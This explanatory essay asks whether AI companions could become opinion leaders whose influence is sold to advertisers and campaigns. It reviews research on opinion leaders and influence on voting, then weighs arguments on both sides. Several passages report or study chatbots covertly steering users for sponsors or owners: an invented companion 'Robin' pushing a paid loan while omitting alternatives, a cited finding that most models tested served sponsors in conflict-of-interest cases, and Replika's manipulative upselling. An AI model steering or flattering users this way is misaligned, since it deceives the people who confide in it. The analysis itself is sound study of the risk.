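# AI Companions as Trusted Opinion Leaders and the Sale of Their Influence

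## How acquaintances shape opinions, and what an AI companion is

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for a continuing personal relationship. Companies build some chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, for this purpose, but people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT. An opinion leader is a person who others in their circle turn to for advice and whose views shape theirs. Sociologists began using the term in the 1940s for the neighbours, relatives and workmates who seemed to influence people more than newspapers did. If a companion can become an opinion leader for its user, advertisers and political campaigns would pay its maker for that influence. Purchased influence occurs when someone provides payment or another benefit so that a chatbot steers its users towards a product, belief or choice.

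How worrying this is depends first on why acquaintances influence people, and by how much. Researchers have studied that question for more than eighty years. The evidence for their most famous finding is weaker than its fame suggests, and the best experiments since then have mostly measured whether people vote rather than what they think.

### The two-step flow

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues studied how the presidential campaign between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie changed people's minds. They interviewed a panel of about 600 residents of Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November. Radio and the press converted very few of them. People who had changed their vote often mentioned somebody they knew when they explained why. In *The People's Choice* (1944), Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet proposed what became the theory of the two-step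 flow, in which media messages reach many people through opinion leaders, who interpret them and pass them on.

The interviewers asked people whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas, and whether anyone had recently asked for their advice on a political question. Those who said yes counted as opinion leaders, and they reported following the campaign in the media more closely than the rest. The survey did not link leaders to followers, so it could not show the second step, in which an opinion passes from one to the other. Katz (2022), in *His Master's Voice*, recalled that the theory began as a suspicion that these everyday leaders were better informed consumers of political media than the people they influenced.

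For *Personal Influence* (1955), Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld drew on interviews with more than 700 women in Decatur, Illinois, about household purchases, fashion, public affairs and films. The interviewers asked who had influenced a recent decision, then looked for the people the women had named. A report of a specific exchange between two people is better evidence of influence than a person's description of themselves, but it can still be wrong. A woman who says that her sister talked her into a new brand of coffee may have been about to switch anyway. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reviewed the first decade of such work and judged the two-step flow hypothesis largely corroborated and considerably refined. He also noted that each study had found a different way to fit relations between people into a survey designed for individuals.

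Later researchers found that the flow often takes other routes. *Parasocial Opinion Leadership* (Stehr, Rössler and colleagues, 2015) summarises the main revisions. Deutschmann and Danielson found in 1960 that news of major importance reaches most people directly. Troldahl and Van Dam found in 1965 that leaders and followers swap roles from one situation to the next, so that much apparent opinion leadership was actually opinion sharing. Robinson found in 1976 that the media reach people with little interest in a topic directly, rather than through opinion leaders. This fits poorly with the original theory, in which opinion leaders were supposed to serve those very people.

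The theory's lasting contribution is its account of what opinion leaders do with a message. Passing it on matters less than choosing which news deserves attention and judging what people like us should make of it. Katz tied the role to three attributes, which Stehr and colleagues quote: who one is, what one knows and whom one knows. Opinion leadership also varies by subject, so a friend who influences our view of a candidate may have no effect on which shoes we buy.

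### What the experiments on voting found

Surveys of friends cannot by themselves show whether friends influence each other, because people choose friends who already resemble them. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* recounts the best-known dispute over this problem. Christakis and Fowler found, in long-running health records from Framingham, Massachusetts, that people were more likely to become obese after a friend, sibling or spouse had. Critics showed that such data cannot separate influence from the clustering of similar people. In a study of one social media app, Aral and colleagues attributed at least half of the seemingly contagious adoptions to similarity alone.

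Random assignment gets around the problem. Voting suits it well, since many American states publish who voted, though never for whom.

*Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson 2008) has the cleanest design. Canvassers visited households with two registered voters and gave whoever opened the door either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, an appeal to recycle. Nickerson then checked whether the other voter in the household had turned out. In both experiments, about 60 percent of the effect passed on to the housemate. If an appeal made the person at the door ten percentage points more likely to vote, the housemate became about six points more likely to vote.

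A British experiment points the same way. Before the 2012 election of a Police and Crime Commissioner, Foos and de Rooij randomly chose two-voter households in Birmingham for a telephone call that encouraged voting. Many people never took the call, which complicates a simple comparison. *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020) reanalyses the data to allow for this, and estimates a gain in turnout of about 7 percentage points for people who took the call when their housemate did not, and about 10 points for people who got no call but lived with someone who took one. The second figure may well be larger only by chance, but the indirect effect was clearly substantial compared with the direct one.

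Measuring influence among acquaintances less close than housemates takes a very large sample. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) used Facebook users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million American adults who opened the site saw a banner that urged them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and up to six profile pictures of friends who had already pressed it. About 611,000 saw the same banner without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no banner. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

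The banner with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, and the one without faces had no effect. Bond and colleagues then tested whether a user's banner affected that user's friends. They ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on the site and counted the top fifth as close, about ten people for the average user. For each close friend who had received the banner with faces, a person became 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The researchers found no sign that the other 139 or so friends affected voting, although these weaker ties did make people slightly more likely to press the button. They estimated that the banner brought out 60,000 voters directly and 280,000 more through close friends.

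That ratio is the study's best-known result and the one that needs the most caution. Chance alone would have produced per-friend estimates between −0.181 and 0.174, so 0.224 is only slightly above that range. The researchers acknowledge that their line between close and other friends was arbitrary, and they did not randomise closeness. Frequent contacts on Facebook tend to live near each other, and the researchers think it plausible that ordinary conversation outside Facebook accounted for part of the effect.

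A repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election made the finding more credible, though the estimated effect was smaller. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) matched 15 million users to voting records. The banner's direct effect was 0.17 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 0.24 points after adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010. Each close friend who received the banner added about 0.10 points, a statistically significant effect. The experiment also tested news feed stories about friends' voting, separately from the banner, and these produced no further spread among close friends.

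Facebook's experiment measured the effect of having an acquaintance who had seen a message and might or might not mention it. Two other experiments found far larger effects when an acquaintance set out to persuade.

Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, studied Outvote, an app whose users queued their phone contacts and texted them reminders to vote in the 2018 midterms. The app secretly skipped each queued contact with a 5 percent probability, creating a control group. Among 27,464 contacts with reliable records, being assigned a text raised turnout by about 2 percentage points. The estimated effect on contacts who received a text because of the assignment was 8.3 points, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 15.3. Texts from organisations raised turnout in the same election by 0.25 points, according to Northeastern University's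 *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*.

The interval is wide because the control group had only 1,454 people, and the true effect could be near the lower end. The researchers estimate that 98 percent of the texts friends sent used the app's default wording or a slight variant, so eloquence does not explain why these texts worked better than an organisation's boilerplate.

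The largest effect comes from the smallest study, Green and McClellan's *Turnout Nation* (2020), which followed 43 volunteer "captains" before local elections in 2019. Each captain listed about twenty friends, relatives or neighbours, and the researchers randomly chose half of them for the captain to encourage to vote. Across 773 voters, turnout was 13.2 percentage points higher in the encouraged half, against a base of 32 percent. The gain was 17.1 points in Ohio, where an organiser contacted the captains almost daily, and 9.5 points elsewhere, though that difference could be due to chance. These were low-profile municipal elections, in which many people who think of themselves as voters stay at home. Fewer of them stay at home in a presidential election, so captains would have fewer people to mobilise.

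The effect of one acquaintance ranges from 0.1 to 13 points, and most of the variation seems to come from how much the acquaintance did.

### Getting people to vote is not changing their minds

All of these experiments concern turnout. Green and McClellan reprint the captains' instructions, which told them not to mention a candidate or a party. About 88 percent of the Outvote texts belonged to nonpartisan campaigns. Most of the people contacted already agreed that voting is good, and a friend got them to act on that belief, which is easier than getting someone to prefer a different candidate.

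Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, added nine of their own, and estimated the average effect on candidate choice at zero. Exceptions were rare, such as when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. These experiments tested campaigns rather than friends, so they don't show that friends also fail to change votes. But they do show that we can't assume friends shift votes by about eight points just because they raise turnout by that much. The evidence on whether friends change each other's political views is still largely the kind Lazarsfeld had, which doesn't clearly separate friends' influence on each other from their existing similarity.

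### Influencers, and opinion leaders one never meets

The closest thing to an experiment on trusted figures changing people's views comes from social media, and it involves figures the audience has never met. The idea that such people could be opinion leaders is older than social media. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described the "parasocial" experience of television viewers, who came to feel that they knew a presenter. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a figure or system that does not return it as a person would. Stehr and colleagues combined this idea with the older theory of opinion leadership. They argue that a media personality becomes a parasocial opinion leader when the bond leads a viewer to credit that person with certain qualities, and the person then informs the viewer and simplifies matters, offers orientation, or arouses interest in a subject. They distinguish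 this from being persuaded by a single good argument, because the bond carries over from one broadcast to the next and affects how the viewer processes each new statement. Their evidence was an exploratory set of interviews with television viewers, which is enough to show that some people describe their viewing in these terms.

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with a randomised experiment in *How social media creators shape mass politics*. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged most of them to start following five social media creators from August to December 2024. Some were given progressive creators who covered politics most of the time. Others were given creators who mostly posted about food, fashion or entertainment and occasionally touched on policy, or creators who avoided politics altogether. One comparison group was given no one to follow, and another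 received similar progressive messages by text and email. Because few people follow strangers on request, the researchers paid part of the sample $20 for passing each of nine fortnightly quizzes about the creators' videos. The main results concern the paid group, whose members watched about 11 to 15 videos per creator.

Compared with following non-political creators, following either kind of progressive creator moved policy views to the left by about 0.1 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers are spread). That is enough to move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile. When participants chose a cause to donate to, the share going to liberal causes rose by about 10 percentage points. Some of the difference in views arose because people who followed non-political creators drifted to the right, probably because they spent more time on platforms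 where right-leaning content was doing well. The creators generally had larger effects than the texts and emails, but they had no detectable effect on turnout, protest or other activity.

The mostly apolitical group is the most relevant to the sale of influence. Its creators were fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, a programme that paid them less than the market rate to make around ten nonpartisan policy videos each in their own voice. Only a fifth of their output was political, compared with 77 percent for the political creators, yet in the field experiment they moved policy views at least as much, and participants rated them more informative and more trustworthy. Chmel and colleagues conclude that the cheaper way to gain political influence is through people who rarely mention politics.

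These findings call for some caution. Some of the paper's co-authors manage the initiative, although they had no access to the data. Persuasion was greatest among participants who felt most connected to their creators, but the study did not randomly assign that feeling, and people who like a creator may be more willing to agree with them. People can also lose this kind of trust. The paper cites work by Kim and York on Instagram influencers who suddenly turned political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began and then lost loyal commenters.

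Friends affected turnout, but their effect on views is unproven, whereas creators changed views but not turnout. Turnout in the 2024 election was already very high, which may fully explain why creators didn't affect it. Another possible explanation is that a friend might ask whether someone voted, while a creator will never find out.

### Why acquaintances persuade: a checklist

Based on this record, acquaintances have seven things that a stranger or an advertisement usually lacks. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

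The first reason acquaintances shape opinions is trust. It is the natural explanation for the Outvote result, where a friend's name above a stock message seems to have made most of the difference, and it fits the ratings that participants gave the creators. Similarity is another long-standing explanation, since the opinion leaders of Erie County and Decatur were much like the people around them, but it is also the factor most easily confused with influence in observational data. A friend also has no apparent motive to sell. Appearing to have no motive can be enough, because the paid creators of 2024 had a sponsor and their audience still found them more trustworthy than the openly political ones.

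Friends can fit what they say to the listener. Turnout Nation told its captains to prefer meetings and phone calls, which let them hear and address each voter's worries. This tailoring probably helps, though the Outvote texts show that it is not necessary. Repeated contact has somewhat better support, since the captains returned to voters repeatedly and participants saw each creator a dozen times or more. Friends can also reach people who, as Green and McClellan point out, have become very good at avoiding calls and messages from strangers.

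Social pressure has the strongest experimental support of the seven, and it does not require a friend. Before a 2006 Michigan primary, Gerber, Green and Larimer mailed a single letter to each of tens of thousands of households. A letter about civic duty raised turnout by about 2 percentage points. A letter that listed the voting records of the household and its neighbours, and promised an update after the election, raised it by about 8. Friends apply the same pressure more gently than these letters did, and for longer.

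The last item is accountability for bad advice. A friend who recommends a bad car will have to face the complaints, and so has a reason to be careful. This seems right and may be why people trust friends, but none of the experiments above varied it. Green and McClellan use "accountability" for the reverse case, in which a voter who has promised to vote must later face the captain, and that belongs under social pressure.

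People can be paid to influence even their own friends and relatives. Turnout Nation's *Research Reports* list a 2022 trial in Texas in which most of the captains received a one-time payment for doing so.

### What counts as a companion, and how many people have one

The definition at the start of this section depends on how someone uses an AI, so it includes ChatGPT for a person who tells it about a failing marriage every evening and excludes Replika for a person who opens it once out of curiosity. This makes companions hard to count, because companies report users and downloads, not relationships. The figures below date from 2025, and today's are probably higher.

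Dedicated companion apps have a large audience by the standards of most media, though a small one for AI. The market research firm Appfigures counted about 220 million downloads worldwide by July 2025, but many people download such an app and then stop using it. Character.AI, one of the biggest services, had around 20 million monthly users that year. Companion use was already common among teenagers. In a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 that Common Sense Media published in 2025, 72 percent had tried an AI companion at least once and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month.

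General chatbots have the reverse proportions, with many users but a small share of conversations about personal matters. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reported some 700 million weekly users by July of that year. It classified only 1.9 percent of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4 percent as games and role play. Anthropic reported similar findings for its assistant, Claude, in the same year. People sought emotional support or personal advice in 2.9 percent of conversations, and companionship or role play in fewer than one in 200. But ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, and 1.9 percent of that is roughly 340 million. Most of those messages probably came from people with a passing question about a boyfriend or a boss, and the data do not show how many came from people who confide in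 the chatbot regularly. It is still quite possible that more people confide in general assistants than in companion apps.

### The checklist applied to companions

| Why acquaintances persuade | Does a companion have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replies fitted to the listener | Plainly yes | It answers what the user has just written, and many products also store details from earlier conversations |
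| Repeated contact | Plainly yes | It is available at any hour, and the user starts the conversation |
| Trust | May have | Some users confide in it; whether the bond adds persuasive power is a question for experiments |
| Similarity | May have | It can share a user's tastes and turns of phrase, but not their street, wages or vote |
| No apparent motive to sell | May have | Nothing in the conversation need reveal a sponsor, though the company behind it has to earn money |
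| Social pressure | May have, in part | It can express disappointment, but no neighbour or mutual friend will hear of it |
| Accountability for bad advice | Plainly no | It does not live with the result or lose a friend over it |

An AI companion's maker can lose a subscriber or face a lawsuit, but this is a manufacturer's accountability, which works slowly and only for harm that somebody can trace. A friend is cautious because they will have to face you next week, and nothing in a conversation with a chatbot replaces that, not even a warm apology.

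It is harder to say whether AI companions exert social pressure. Much of the pressure in the voting experiments came from other people knowing what a person had done, and a private chat involves no other people. But some companions are relationship-seeking, meaning that they invite a bond through simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest. A user who would be embarrassed to let such a companion down is under a kind of pressure, though it may not equal the pressure a neighbour exerts.

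On this list, a companion seems more like the creators of 2024 than like a captain in Ohio. It can be familiar, in frequent contact and apparently disinterested, and it belongs to no social circle that would notice whether the user followed its advice. Unlike a creator with a million followers, it can also answer every user. If the resemblance holds, companions should be better at changing people's opinions than at getting them to vote. This is a guess based on one experiment on creators and a handful on friends, and companions' ability to reply could make it wrong in either direction.

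## The case that AI companions will become opinion leaders for hire

Several writers think companions will be far more persuasive than social media creators, because a companion can store what it learns about each user and keep trying. Three versions of this argument have names. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes a condition in which people trust an AI agent that seems supportive while it pursues goals at odds with their own. Jacobin's *Intimate Advertising, the Next Frontier in AI Manipulation* coins "intimate advertising" for pitches that exploit both a companion's data about a user and the user's attachment to it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a "companionship attack vector", in which designers copy the signals of friendship, users come to feel that they owe the system something, and whoever controls it can take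 advantage of that feeling.

What worries all of them is covert persuasion, an attempt to change someone's mind without telling that person.

### An invented example

Dana lives alone and has talked most evenings for eight months with an AI companion she calls Robin. She tells Robin that her landlord is raising her rent by $200 a month and asks whether she should move. A lender pays Robin's operator $40 for every user who applies for a loan to cover moving costs, so the operator has added a line about the lender to Robin's system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally don't see.

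Robin replies that the flat has made her miserable since the winter, that she said in March she would regret staying, and that a loan from this lender would get her out by summer. Robin doesn't mention that she could haggle with the landlord or that her sister has offered her a spare room.

Everything in the reply is true, and Dana may be right to move. But she cannot find out what Robin would have told her without the $40.

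### The argument in six premises

1. *Users trust companions as they trust friends.* People come to a companion for reassurance and understanding, as Figueroa (2026) argues in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, so they don't listen to it as they would to a salesman. Leibo and colleagues list design choices that strengthen the bond: memory for birthdays and relatives' names, a personality that stays the same from week to week, and replies shaped to one person's tastes. They add that loneliness makes people easier to manipulate. Many people do turn to AI for support. In a sample studied by the UK's AI Security Institute, a third had used it for emotional support or social interaction, and nearly one in ten did so weekly, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Cuddling up to the computer*. But use is not the same as trust. The premise would gain support if users acted on a companion's advice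 about as readily as on a friend's, and on more than one subject. It would fail if they enjoyed the company and ignored the advice, as people do with plenty of their friends.

2. *That trust makes advice persuasive.* Erickson (2025), in *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, draws on the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory from consumer research which holds that people grow sceptical once they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. Someone who trusts the speaker is less likely to notice. Flattery may help too. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, describes a study whose participants rated flattering answers as more trustworthy than balanced ones and could not tell the two apart. To test the premise, it is not enough to show that trusting users are easily persuaded, because some people may simply be both trusting and persuadable. Researchers would have to assign people at random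 to several weeks with a warm companion or a businesslike one, and then have both give the same advice. If the two groups responded alike, the relationship would add nothing.

3. *Companions learn when and how each user can be moved.* The Jacobin essay imagines a companion that sells hiking boots. It has data on the user's hobbies, recent stress and favourite brand, and it sends a link when the user is most likely to buy. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) adds a record of how the person reacted to earlier promotions, which an agent could use to choose its small talk. Barcay (2025), in *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster*, argues that no engineer would need to design such tactics. If a company trained a model to increase advertising revenue, the model could arrive at them by trial and error. This premise combines two claims.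 A companion with a memory already holds the personal details, but it learns which pitch works on whom only if the operator feeds the results back into the system. An experiment could compare companions that use the right person's history with companions that use a stranger's, or none. There is already some reason for doubt, since the Outvote texts worked without tailoring.

4. *Operators need revenue.* Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use from subscriptions, and could earn five times as much with advertising like that on social media. For someone who chats for an hour a day, that is the difference between about $11 and $55 a year. The second figure is an investor's projection, but some operators already use the bond to sell their own upgrades. Figueroa recounts a test by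 the legal scholar Claire Boine, who set Replika to friendship mode. Within three minutes and 16 messages, the app had sent her a blurred, suggestive picture and an invitation to subscribe to see it clearly. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) calls such tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They are not inevitable: *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points to Flourish, an app that showed none of the manipulative patterns found in other companions, as a sign that manipulation is a design choice. Company accounts are the best evidence on this premise. It would weaken if operators prospered on subscriptions and kept sponsors out in order to protect them.

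5. *Buyers will pay.* Web users have learned to overlook banner advertisements, and Erickson expects this to push advertisers towards "native" advertising, which takes the form of the content around it. Political money already goes to trusted figures, as it did to the creators of 2024. What would count as evidence is repeat business, meaning sponsors who measure what they got for their money and then buy again. A first campaign shows only curiosity. Sponsors might also stay away for fear of being caught, because people who recognise a disguised advertisement tend to think worse of the brand.

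6. *Users cannot see the sponsorship.* Barcay's example is a 22-year-old who asks a chatbot how to impress at a job interview and receives advice about clothes. The advice is reasonable, but the chatbot may have started with clothes because fashion retailers spend more on advertising than career counsellors do. A sponsor who pays for emphasis leaves nothing for a fact-checker to correct. Researchers can test this premise by showing people sponsored and unsponsored replies and asking which are which. If people can tell, or if a plain label removes the effect, the premise fails.

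An unstated assumption behind the list is that a chatbot will serve a sponsor at the user's expense. This is probably the safest assumption in the argument, since *Ads in AI Chatbots?* found that most of the models it tested did so in many conflict-of-interest situations.

The argument does not depend on all of its premises. If the relationship added no persuasive power, a sponsor could still steer people through a chatbot, though the chatbot would be acting as a shop assistant rather than an opinion leader. If tailoring did not work, a trusted companion could still push the same product on everyone. But if users could always see the sponsorship, this would be ordinary advertising delivered through a chatbot, and without willing buyers, no influence would be sold.

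### How a companion differs from a search advertisement or an influencer

Both comparisons are natural, because companies have sold search results for a quarter-century and creators' endorsements for more than a decade, and society has coped.

*Advertising in AI models* describes a conventional search engine as showing a ranked list with labelled sponsored places. The user sees the advertisement next to its rivals and can scroll past it. A chatbot usually gives a single answer, and hidden instructions can shape all of it. The chatbot can also respond to the user's objections. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an early 2026 essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist, compares the difference to reading a textbook versus talking with its author. If Dana had searched for "moving loans", she would at least have known that she was shopping.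 Instead, she asked Robin whether to move, and the loan came up as part of the answer.

Influencers are a closer match, since their followers trust them and feel they know them. But influencers speak in public, so a rival can mock the endorsement, a journalist can ask who paid for it, and followers can complain in comments that other followers will read. Only Dana reads Robin's reply. Another user with the same question may get different wording and a different sponsor, so the two might not notice a pattern even if they compared replies. Sponsored replies can still become public when users post screenshots or employees leak documents.

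One system can also hold a vast number of these relationships at once. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) calls this parallelisation and mentions the film *Her*, in which the hero's AI girlfriend is talking with 8,316 other people and in love with 641 of them. A sponsor could buy the influence of millions of companions with one contract, whereas buying that of several million ordinary friends would mean approaching them one by one, and many would refuse or tell others about the offer. A chatbot can also fake warmth indefinitely, while humans, as the paper points out, find it tiring to display feelings they do not have.

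Leibo and colleagues distinguish this from impersonation fraud, in which a cloned voice or a fake bank employee has to convince the victim for only a few minutes. A companion builds trust over months, and much of its advice in that time may be good. That good record makes the eventual sponsored suggestion harder to pick out.

In *The Next Disinformation Battlefield Is Private*, Flore expects public platforms to keep circulating political stories while conversational agents interpret them and fit them to a person's own circumstances. Companions would then have a role close to the one Katz and Lazarsfeld gave to opinion leaders. In their two-step flow, however, the interpreter was a neighbour, who, unlike a companion, had no owner.

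### Steering purchases and steering votes

This case makes two separate claims: a modest one, that sponsors will steer what people buy, and a strong one, that they will steer what people believe and how they vote. Writers who make the case often move from shopping to elections within a sentence.

Figueroa makes the modest claim that a single hidden promotion does the user little harm, but that many together transfer a great deal of money and spoil conversations that people entered for comfort. Muldoon and Parke likewise expect product recommendations "framed as personal advice". Muldoon predicts in *Love Machines*, which Cooper reviews in *AI partners who can't say no*, that companions with product placement will make Facebook's targeted advertising look like "a flat-footed door-to-door salesman". Barcay's examples are also commercial, though he thinks human autonomy is at stake.

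Erickson started with the modest claim in his 2025 paper, for which he prompted ChatGPT to write imaginary advertisements for a user with symptoms of depression. The first was a mattress banner below the answer. The others appeared inside the answer and promoted a "refreshing Pepsi", an antidepressant and finally vodka as a quick lift. He was demonstrating what an operator could do and did not suggest that ChatGPT was doing it. His 2026 paper widens the claim by adding political propaganda to the list of harms, along with behavioural nudging and surveillance.

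Schneier on Security makes both claims, asking whether a hotel chain pays for each recommendation and whether a party has paid to slant an answer about politics. The Jacobin essay is mostly about shopping but says that companies could also steer users towards political candidates. Leibo and colleagues warn in general terms about manipulation by companions, but their electoral example is a bot farm that promotes a candidate through thousands of fake profiles, which is brief impersonation rather than companionship.

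The historian Yuval Noah Harari is the best-known advocate of the strong claim. In an essay that Marketing Magazine reprinted, he calls intimacy "the most efficient weapon" in a political battle for minds and hearts. His later New York Times piece, *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?* (2024), argues that a close friend can change our opinions in a way that mass media cannot, and that AI can now mass-produce such closeness. His evidence is the case of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who lost his job after saying publicly that he believed the company's chatbot was sentient. The case shows that a chatbot can move someone to put his job at risk, but it involves only one person, and nobody had set out to persuade him.

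Knox and colleagues offer a more careful version of the argument as a set of hypotheses to test. They propose that as companions take up more of people's social lives, a smaller share of the influence on those people will come from other humans, and whoever controls the companions could push a whole population in one direction. They cite two signs that owners can steer a model's political answers. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 misrepresents the status of Taiwan and the treatment of the Uyghurs, and an instruction to xAI's Grok restricted what it said about Elon Musk and Donald Trump. Both cases show central control over a model's answers, but neither shows that users changed their minds.

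Scale makes the strong claim frightening even if each effect is small. Suppose a million voters in a closely divided state confide in the same companion, and it moves one in a hundred of them from one candidate to the other. The margin changes by 20,000 votes, and no opponent has heard the message or had a chance to answer it.

Moving even one in a hundred may be hard, though. Dana already had a reason to move, and the lender only needed her to fill in one form on one Sunday. If the lender were replaced by a landlords' association that opposes a rent cap on the November ballot, Robin would have to talk her out of a measure that would save her money, and her new opinion would have to last through news reports and talks with her sister until polling day. Kalla and Broockman found that election campaigns mostly fail at this kind of persuasion. Harari would answer that those campaigns sent strangers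 and a companion is a friend, but nobody has yet proved that even friends change each other's votes.

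## The case that the influence will stay small or can be sold openly

Sceptics, many of them political scientists, doubt that chatbots will have much influence over people's beliefs for anyone to buy. Companies that sell advertising argue that sponsors can reach people through chatbots honestly, as long as the advertisements are labelled and kept out of the answers. Accepting one argument doesn't require accepting the other, and they conflict in places.

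### A message must arrive before it can convince

The sceptics start from an account of public opinion that the political scientist John Zaller published in 1992. A message changes someone's mind only if that person receives it, which means coming across it and taking it in, and then accepts it. The two steps multiply:

chance of changing a mind = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

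Suppose a chatbot raises a topic with one user in ten and convinces one in ten of those, or one user in a hundred overall. A researcher who paid everyone to hear the same argument would find that it convinced one in ten, which would overstate the chatbot's everyday influence tenfold.

In Zaller's account, following politics closely makes people more likely to receive a message but also less likely to accept it, because they have firmer views with which to reject it. People who ignore politics would be easier to convince, but they seldom hear the argument.

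Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied both steps to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They judged that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, because it was hard to get many voters to talk to one. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

Political conversations with chatbots are rare. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* put politics at about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, 66th out of 189 topics. Only 3 percent of those conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported on 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and in about one in ten thousand the user asked whom or what to vote for. A much broader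 category, which included following the news and finding government services, made up 5.75 percent. Both counts cover only Claude, and people may talk about politics more or less with a companion app.

A chatbot could instead bring up the topic itself. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by secretly instructing an assistant to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening. They chose the subject because it touches on jobs and money, which people discuss far more often than abortion or immigration. Still, only a third of the users had encountered the topic after five weeks, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the platform. By the end, the assistant had raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four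 in ten users had never seen it mentioned. Users' views moved about a tenth as far as they did after one openly persuasive conversation.

The rarity of the argument does not fully explain that result. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as users whose conversations had offered few, but they were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something else is much weaker than a sustained argument. If so, a chatbot would have to argue at length to persuade people much, and they would notice it doing so.

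The sceptics agree that AI can argue well. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat skilled people who had strong incentives to win. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts such findings but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, because getting someone's attention is harder. He argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that even when a message reaches people, they look for reasons to discount what they dislike. They already do this with politicians and newspapers they distrust, and he expects them to do the same with chatbots.

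The 2026 midterms provide some support. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign that used a chatbot to text voters. Only 1.7 percent replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people contacted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans bought about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than their polling. This is weak evidence, because the advertisements were not conversations and many other things affected the result. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also trusts the apparent lack of real-world effects more than the experiments, and places AI's persuasive ability between that of a median person and a median professional.

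### Where the argument from rarity is weaker

A campaign that texts strangers has to win their attention, but a companion already has its user's. Dana, the invented user whose companion Robin recommends a sponsor's loan, starts the conversation herself most evenings, so the sponsor only has to wait for the right topic to come up.

A companion may not have to wait long for a conversation in which it could influence a purchase. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 percent, but everyday money and work topics came up in 4.5 percent. Many of those conversations could give a lender, a recruitment agency or a budgeting app a chance to promote itself. The sceptics' argument therefore applies mainly to the strong claim about beliefs and votes, and much less to the modest claim about purchases.

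Political conversations are also rarer at some times of year than at others. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5 percent of American conversations with Claude on Election Day concerned elections or voting, about ten times the share in late September. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood, but people were much more likely to ask for help deciding when the contest was a judicial race or a ballot measure. The rent cap on Dana's ballot is the kind of measure she might ask for help deciding on.

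The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a liberal Democrat named Taylor asked Claude how to vote strategically for mayor to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Nothing suggests that anyone had paid for this answer. If someone had, Claude would not have needed to bring up politics, because Taylor had already done so.

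Velez and colleagues recognise that a chatbot has its best opportunity to influence users when they raise politics, but argue that such users are probably the most politically engaged and so the hardest to sway. This argument is convincing for a presidential election, but less so for a vote on county judges, about whom even a devoted reader of political news may know nothing.

### What people do when they recognise persuasion

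The sceptics' other main argument is that users will notice attempts to get around these limits. It draws on persuasion knowledge, the theory behind Erickson's point about trusting users. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out the theory in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). Over a lifetime, people learn how persuaders work, and they combine this with what they know about the speaker and the subject. Once they see an action as a tactic, they interpret it differently. For example, a customer enjoys a shop assistant's compliment about a jacket until she remembers that the assistant works on commission.

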